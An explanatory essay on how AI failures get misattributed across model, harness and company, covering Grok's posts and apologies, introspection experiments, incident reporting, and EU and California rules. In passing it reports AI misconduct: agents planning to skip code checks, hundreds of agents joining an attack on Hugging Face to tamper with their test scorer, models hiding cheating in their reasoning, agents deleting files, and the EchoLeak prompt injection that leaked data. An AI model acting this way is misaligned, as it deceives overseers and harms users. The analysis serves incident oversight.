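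Another incident, in July 2025, shows the limits of this check. Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI traced them to an update in code "upstream of the @grok bot", which it described as independent of the language model, as NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports. A published prompt would expose such a fault only if the update had changed the published text. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025) reports that Musk described the model as "too eager to please and easy to manipulate". xAI's statement points to the product layer and Musk's to the model, but both could be partly right, since an update can feed a model bad input that another model might have resisted. Full Fact welcomed the public prompts but argued that changing prompts without changing training data would alter Grok's style more than its substance.

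### Experiments on introspection

So far the questions have mostly been about events outside the model. When a user asks about the model's own workings, the model might have information that no observer has. Researchers say a model has privileged access if it can report on itself better than an outsider who sees the same behaviour.

The best-known test is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. When given the pattern for text in capital letters, one model described an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings.

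If a model detects only about 20% of injected concepts, its report of one is much more informative than its denial. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model never raises a false alarm. If it reports nothing, the chance that they injected one falls only from 50% to about 44%.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar test on a smaller, open model with 32 billion parameters, which did much worse without help. When the researchers simply asked whether there had been an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. Better prompting greatly improved the model's performance, so it held more information than its first answer revealed. How a user phrases a question may therefore affect what a model can report, as well as what it tends to report.

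Other tests have found no special access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) asked models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

Training can help models report on themselves. In work by Binder and colleagues, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the same facts. The paper on grammar argues that this might reflect differences between the two models instead of introspection. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models drew on privileged access when trained to explain what interpretability methods had found inside them. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model's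 trained explanations kept up with changes in its behaviour even though the training examples stayed the same. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universal or reliable.

Given these results, Erdal's claim that a language model "cannot meaningfully explain itself" is somewhat too strong. But the results don't help much with questions about the product layer, because the experiments concern the model's own activations and behaviour. Even a model with perfect introspection could not observe a classifier that ran before the model received the message.

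The closest test of a model's knowledge about the product concerns temperature, the randomness setting, which the model does not see as text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) found that models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models. They could apparently judge only how random a text looked, which any reader can do.

Injecting a concept is similar to using steering vectors, which Anthropic listed among the possible methods for its hidden limits on Fable 5. A model might therefore sometimes notice that kind of interference, although the 20% figure came from a model that was asked directly under laboratory conditions. In another test from the same paper, researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called the word an accident. When the researchers also injected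 the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as its own and could invent a reason for it.

In the nurse's case, the model might therefore have some ability to detect that it did not write "I'm not comfortable with that". It would still have no record that a classifier had acted unless the developer added one to the conversation. Adding one would be a small change, similar to giving Replit's agent the documentation on rollbacks.

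### A chatbot's apology as a company's statement

Journalists have also treated chatbots' explanations as if they came from someone with knowledge of the facts. Around the end of 2025, X users were using Grok to turn photographs of women and girls into sexualised images. One image showed two girls whom Grok's own text estimated to be between 12 and 16. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reproduces the apology that followed and shows that a user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". The note expressed deep regret, blamed "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter.

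Another request, for "a defiant non-apology", produced a note that dismissed the image as "just pixels". Neither note was better evidence of xAI's position than the other, but news organisations reported the remorseful one. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* lists the headlines. Newsweek wrote that Grok "apologizes", Reuters that "Grok says safeguard lapses led to" the images, and CNBC that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. User Mag reports that The Guardian and Ars Technica also quoted Grok as apologising. xAI's only official response was an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

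The model could have learned what the image showed from the conversation or from posts on X. It had no evident source for the claim that xAI was reviewing its safeguards. Days later, Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, according to a Wired count that Techdirt quotes. Reuters changed its headline, but most of the other headlines were still online when Techdirt published its criticism.

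Critics argued that such headlines let xAI's executives avoid questions. The headlines gave readers the false impression that the company had responded. Whether readers also blamed xAI less is unknown, and the blame experiments are only weak evidence that they did. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* suggests that reporters should have led with the automatic email.

The objection to the headlines doesn't depend on whether Grok can be sorry. Much of the criticism rests on the claim that it can't, because it has no awareness, and that may be true. But a company's apology matters because someone with authority issued it, and others can hold the company to what it promised. Even a chatbot with real remorse would not speak for xAI unless xAI had authorised it to.

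xAI makes the distinction harder by publishing its own statements through Grok's account. Its apology for the antisemitic posts of July 2025 appeared there. Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, wrote that the chatbot had apologised, but judged that the posts "appear to be an official statement from xAI" and not generated text. Platformer made the opposite slip in May, when it credited Grok with the promise to publish its prompts, although the promise was xAI's. A separate account for company statements would spare reporters and readers from having to guess.

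## What misattribution does to incident reports and public oversight

The headlines that credited Grok with an apology may have misled people who rely on incident records as well as those who read the news. Public databases of AI incidents take much of their material from the press, so a reporter's mistake about who did what can become part of the record. Private complaints go to a company's support desk and sometimes on to a regulator. In both cases, one person notices something and describes it, then other people sort the description and decide what to do, and someone can get the cause wrong at each step.

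### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

Detecting a fault is a separate job from diagnosing its cause. Users noticed Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026, but many misjudged the cause.

Companies need that help because automated monitors mainly catch what their designers thought to look for. An assistant that forgets a decision it made ten minutes earlier, but keeps a calm tone, may set off none of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of monitoring: filters that check inputs and outputs as they pass, slower classifiers that review flagged conversations afterwards, and periodic reviews of the logs. It also cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those people may include engineers and business customers, so the share for chat assistants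 could be quite different.

Diagnosing an incident takes information that users don't have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer support agent that looks up each customer's past orders. The order database limits how often the agent can query it, and when the agent reaches the limit, it falls back on generic advice, which looks to the customer like a lack of effort.

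Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors include training data and methods, the system prompt and the harness (which they call scaffolding). Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information the agent had. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, and the term describes behaviour without assuming a humanlike mind. The groups overlap, because a weakness from training may cause no trouble until a particular tool or document triggers it.

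Their case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed after researchers reported it. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public information showed that the harness had stopped neither the malicious email nor the leak. It did not show whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or had recognised that it came from someone else and obeyed anyway. The two failures might need different fixes, and distinguishing them would require the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the record of changes to Copilot's defences.

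A useful report therefore gives the observation, the time and a way for the company to find its records. People who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the logs. "It renamed a function it had agreed to leave alone", with an ID, is more useful to an engineer than "you've downgraded it". The user's theory still belongs in the report, separate from the observation, because it is sometimes right.

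A user who spends five weeks arguing with an assistant about its attitude before reporting the problem may also find that the evidence is gone. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would normally store nothing.

### How sorting can hide a fault

Users' guesses about what caused a problem do the most harm when a company sorts reports by them. In a hypothetical example, an update to a coding assistant's harness drops part of the context in long sessions. Over ten days, 200 users report the problem. The support desk tags each report by its main complaint and alerts the engineers when any tag reaches 100 reports.

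| Tag | Reports | A typical complaint | Team that receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 70 | "It does half the job and stops" | Model training |
| Downgraded | 60 | "You've swapped in a cheaper model" | Public relations |
| Lost memory | 45 | "It forgot what we agreed" | Memory store |
| Hiding something | 25 | "It won't tell me why it changed the file" | Safety |

No tag reaches 100 reports, so the desk doesn't alert the engineers. Yet all 200 users saw the assistant behave as if an earlier part of the session had never happened. If the desk had used a single tag for that symptom, 20 reports a day would have triggered an alert on the fifth day.

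Lowering the threshold to 50 would help less than it seems to. If each tag's reports arrived at a steady rate, "lazy" would trigger an alert on the eighth day and "downgraded" on the ninth, but both alerts would go to teams with no reason to look at the harness. The users who wrote "lost memory" came closest, but even their reports would lead the company to check a memory store that was working normally. A lower threshold would also produce more false alarms, and Sidhu and colleagues already count the volume of alerts as a burden on the staff who check them.

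Sorting by symptom also has a drawback, because different faults can look alike. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harms. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign, but someone using broad categories could record both as the same kind of collision. A support desk can limit both problems by keeping the symptom, the user's guess and the confirmed cause in separate fields, and leaving the last one empty until somebody has checked.

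Software that groups reports automatically could repeat the desk's mistake. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, treats an event as a variant of an earlier incident if the two have similar causes, harms and system characteristics. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes linking new reports to existing incidents by similarity of meaning. That should work well when several newspapers describe one event. But if reports contain more theory than observation, the software could group two unrelated complaints about laziness and separate related ones that say "lazy" and "lost memory".

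### When real conduct looks like a glitch

The opposite error can occur when nothing in the assistant is broken. In another invented example, a coding agent tends to delete files that get in its way. In one month, 120 users report missing files, and most call it a bug. The company adds a confirmation step before any deletion, and the next month it receives ten reports.

The model still tries to delete the files, even though the fall in reports seems to confirm that the product was at fault. Developers who run the model in their own software have no confirmation step, and the next model may inherit the tendency if the company trains it the same way. Only a test with the confirmation step switched off would show whether the tendency is gone or the product is blocking it.

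Ordinary fault reports can easily leave out an AI system's part in a failure. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. Someone who reported only that the computer would not start would probably get advice about the operating system. The excessive flattery of GPT-4o in April 2025 was hard to trace for a different reason. OpenAI suspected several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, and the cause was not obvious even to the company.

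A model's written reasoning can help show whether a failure came from the model's conduct or from a malfunction. In one test, an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. Someone who saw only the missing checks could have blamed a broken testing tool. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, needed the agents' reasoning to establish why hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the most common reason was to learn how the scorer of their test worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

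A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it does not always match what produced the answer. Companies can also make it less reliable through training. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which strong penalties for reasoning about cheating led models to hide the behaviour. A company that trains a model to write more innocent-looking reasoning may therefore lose its best means of distinguishing an error from a deliberate act.

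Much of this conduct does no lasting harm, because a backup exists or a colleague catches the change, so people seldom report it. Yet a deletion that was restored from a backup may warn a company of a problem before it does lasting harm. Aviation and other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

Which error is worse depends on the case. A context fault can annoy many people at once, but it ends when the company repairs the harness, whereas a model's tendency to delete files or deceive may appear rarely but remains in every product that uses the same weights. Companies also have reasons to prefer one explanation over another. "A bug, now fixed" is less alarming than "our model deceives people", but "the model made a mistake" may be more comfortable than admitting to a cut in computing power. Ezell and colleagues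 point out that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

### What public databases record about cause

Outsiders can consult three well-known collections of AI incidents to check a company's explanation. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, both accept submissions from the public. The OECD's incidents monitor draws its cases from the news media.

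The AI Incident Database names the alleged developer and deployer of each system, and AIAAIC lists a system's developer and operator. These fields distinguish between companies but don't distinguish between parts of a product. When one company trains the model and runs the app, its name fills both fields, and a reader can't tell whether the weights or a filter failed.

The AI Incident Database also hosts several classification schemes, on the view that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. In one of them, Goals, Methods, and Failures, editors record technical causes and mark each as "known" or "potential", so they can note a suspicion without presenting it as a finding.

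Another scheme, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, records which entity caused the event, whether the event was intentional, and when it arose. The first two items are closely related to misattribution, but the entity is essentially either a human or an AI, so a classifier's false alarm and a refusal by the model could both be recorded as caused by the AI. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

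The main problem is a lack of evidence, which better categories would not solve. Ezell and colleagues find that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor do not contain activity logs, details of the system or information about its tools, so their editors and software have to infer the cause from public accounts. If a news story repeats a chatbot's apology as an explanation, the chatbot's unchecked guess can enter a database with a newspaper as its source.

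The OECD has separately proposed a common form for reporting incidents that comes closer to telling the model apart from the rest of the product. It distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor, lists causes such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error, and has space to describe failures in the data, the model and the system. An ordinary user could supply some of this information, but only someone with the company's records could reliably say whether the model or the system failed.

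How to count incidents is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that is spread across many people. The 200 reports in the invented example could therefore count as 200 incidents, as one, or as none if each seems too minor to include.

### Who has to report, and whether users can

Mandatory reports come from the companies, so they could contain the evidence that public databases lack. The table sets out the main duties under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes, is the source for the EU rules on high-risk systems, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is the source for the California rules.

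| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI systems | The system's provider | A serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Complain about a suspected breach of the Act |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's provider | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Report to the company, if it has signed the EU's code of practice |
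| California SB 53 | The developer of a frontier model | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report to the state |

Most complaints about assistants fall outside all three. A serious incident under the EU Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provisions that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the first duty in the table has little practical effect.

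The EU rule for high-risk systems partly separates detecting an incident from diagnosing it. A provider must report once a link between the harm and the system is reasonably likely, and it can send an incomplete report first. The link is to the system as a whole, so the provider does not need to know whether the model or a filter failed. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft template similarly leaves the definitive root cause to the final report. A mistaken diagnosis can still delay reporting if the provider blames the user for the harm and does not recognise it as a serious incident.

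The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2026 as the date the Commission starts enforcing them. Companies can voluntarily follow the code of practice to comply. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risks, signatories must give users and others clear channels for reporting incidents. Their own reports to the authorities must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, with a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have one less excuse to wait until they are certain of the cause.

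Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that when one company makes both the model and the system, the EU's AI Office is generally the sole supervisor and will receive the incident reports. The AI Office can then investigate the model and the product layer together, and can order the company to explain its system and keep relevant data. If a hospital's app runs on another company's model, a national authority may be in charge and may be unable to finish its investigation without information about the model. The AI Office can obtain that information and must pass on what is relevant within 30 days.

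Users are in a weaker position. Under the Act, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken its rules can complain to the relevant authority. A user who thinks the assistant is in a bad mood has no breach to allege. If they suspected instead that the company had made an undisclosed change, they could at least name a company and a decision.

California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents directly to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal for this. But the law requires the office to review reports from developers and only allows it to review those from the public. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, but it need not state the cause.

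Recording the wrong cause can determine whether an incident is reported under California's law. The law counts it as a critical safety incident when a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model evades a monitoring system in this way, the developer may have to report it before anyone is harmed. This provision does not apply if the monitor merely crashed, so a developer that wrongly records deception as a crash would leave the state uninformed.

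The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A developer could misuse that exclusion by blaming the harness for what the model did.

The public will see little of the underlying evidence. California exempts the reports from its public records law and publishes only anonymised, aggregated information. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Outsiders will be able to learn how many incidents the state reviewed, but probably not whether a company diagnosed any one of them correctly.

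### Audits by ordinary users

Users can also work together to detect and examine a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. Hong Shen and colleagues call this "everyday algorithm auditing" in a 2021 paper of that name.

In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo previews seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They tested this by posting images with the faces in different positions and comparing the previews. Twitter's own analysis the following year found a racial bias that its earlier tests had missed, with a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people. It also found an 8% departure in favour of women. Some users had also suspected that the software cropped pictures of women to show their bodies, but Twitter found no evidence of this. About three in every 100 pictures of men or women centred on something other than the head, such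 as the number on a sports shirt.

In a 2017 study of hotel ratings, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues examined reviews by 162 people who had independently discovered that a booking site inflated low scores. Some of them tried to work out the formula. The reviewers had an advantage over most users of AI assistants because they could compare the marks they had given with the published score.

An assistant is harder to audit in this way, because two users may not be using the same product. A group could send the same prompt many times in new conversations with memory switched off, and record the time and model name. That might reveal a fault that affects only some accounts. It would not reveal a filter's settings, so the group should publish its results separately from its explanation for them. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people with limited technical knowledge report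 incidents, so nobody knows how well such instructions would work with ordinary users.

### Personifying language in official guidance

People who write forms and rules also describe AI in human terms. Lin cites an analysis that found personification in how UNESCO's guidance on generative AI describes models' behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why such wording matters, which is that a verb such as "says" can lead readers to see its subject as a speaker with intentions.

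This is evidence about language, and it does not show that the language led any official to make a worse decision. Banks found that the framing of a question affects whom people hold responsible, so an incident report form headed "What did the AI do?" may produce more stories about the assistant's motives than one headed "What happened?"

Avoiding every mental term would encourage the opposite error. California's phrase "deceptive techniques" describes a model much as one might describe a person, but it also draws attention to conduct that "software malfunction" would hide. Official language can also fail to distinguish between the parts of a system. Lin criticises a publisher's warning that the organisation running an AI will probably have access to whatever users enter, because the warning treats the weights, logs and stored files as one thing. Lin prefers the US standards agency NIST's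 Generative AI Profile, which separates the original model from its adapted and deployed versions.

### Responsibility without a diagnosis

A lawyer might object that much of this matters only to engineers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot and, as Lin recounts, rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The passenger did not have to show whether the model, an old document or a failed search had produced the error. If courts treat companies this way, a user who blames the wrong part can still recover compensation. Requiring users to diagnose the error first could even help the company, which holds the evidence and can afford experts.

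The objection is persuasive when one company runs the whole service and the rule makes it responsible for whatever the service tells people, but weaker when several companies are involved. If a hospital's app gives a nurse a dangerous answer, the hospital may have written the system prompt, a contractor may have built the memory store, and Anthropic may have trained the model. She could sue all of them, but the court may still have to find out which part failed to divide the cost between them.

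Some legal claims also depend on what a company could reasonably have prevented. Showing that a company should have tested an update is easier with evidence that the update caused the harm. Without that evidence, the user's own mistakes may be what people notice most, and mock jurors have shifted some of the blame from an AI to users and victims.

Paying compensation doesn't fix the fault. An airline could refund every misled passenger and keep the same chatbot if that cost less than finding the cause. Diagnosis matters more for repair than for liability, but regulators still need it because they are responsible for preventing further incidents as well as punishing past ones.

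Repair and investigation can also interfere with each other. A company that reverses a faulty update within the hour protects its users, but it may destroy the only configuration in which anyone could reproduce the fault. For serious incidents involving high-risk systems, the EU Act requires providers to inform the authorities before making changes during an investigation that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Far more faults fall below that threshold, and for those, the company's choice of what to keep determines whether anyone can still check the diagnosis.
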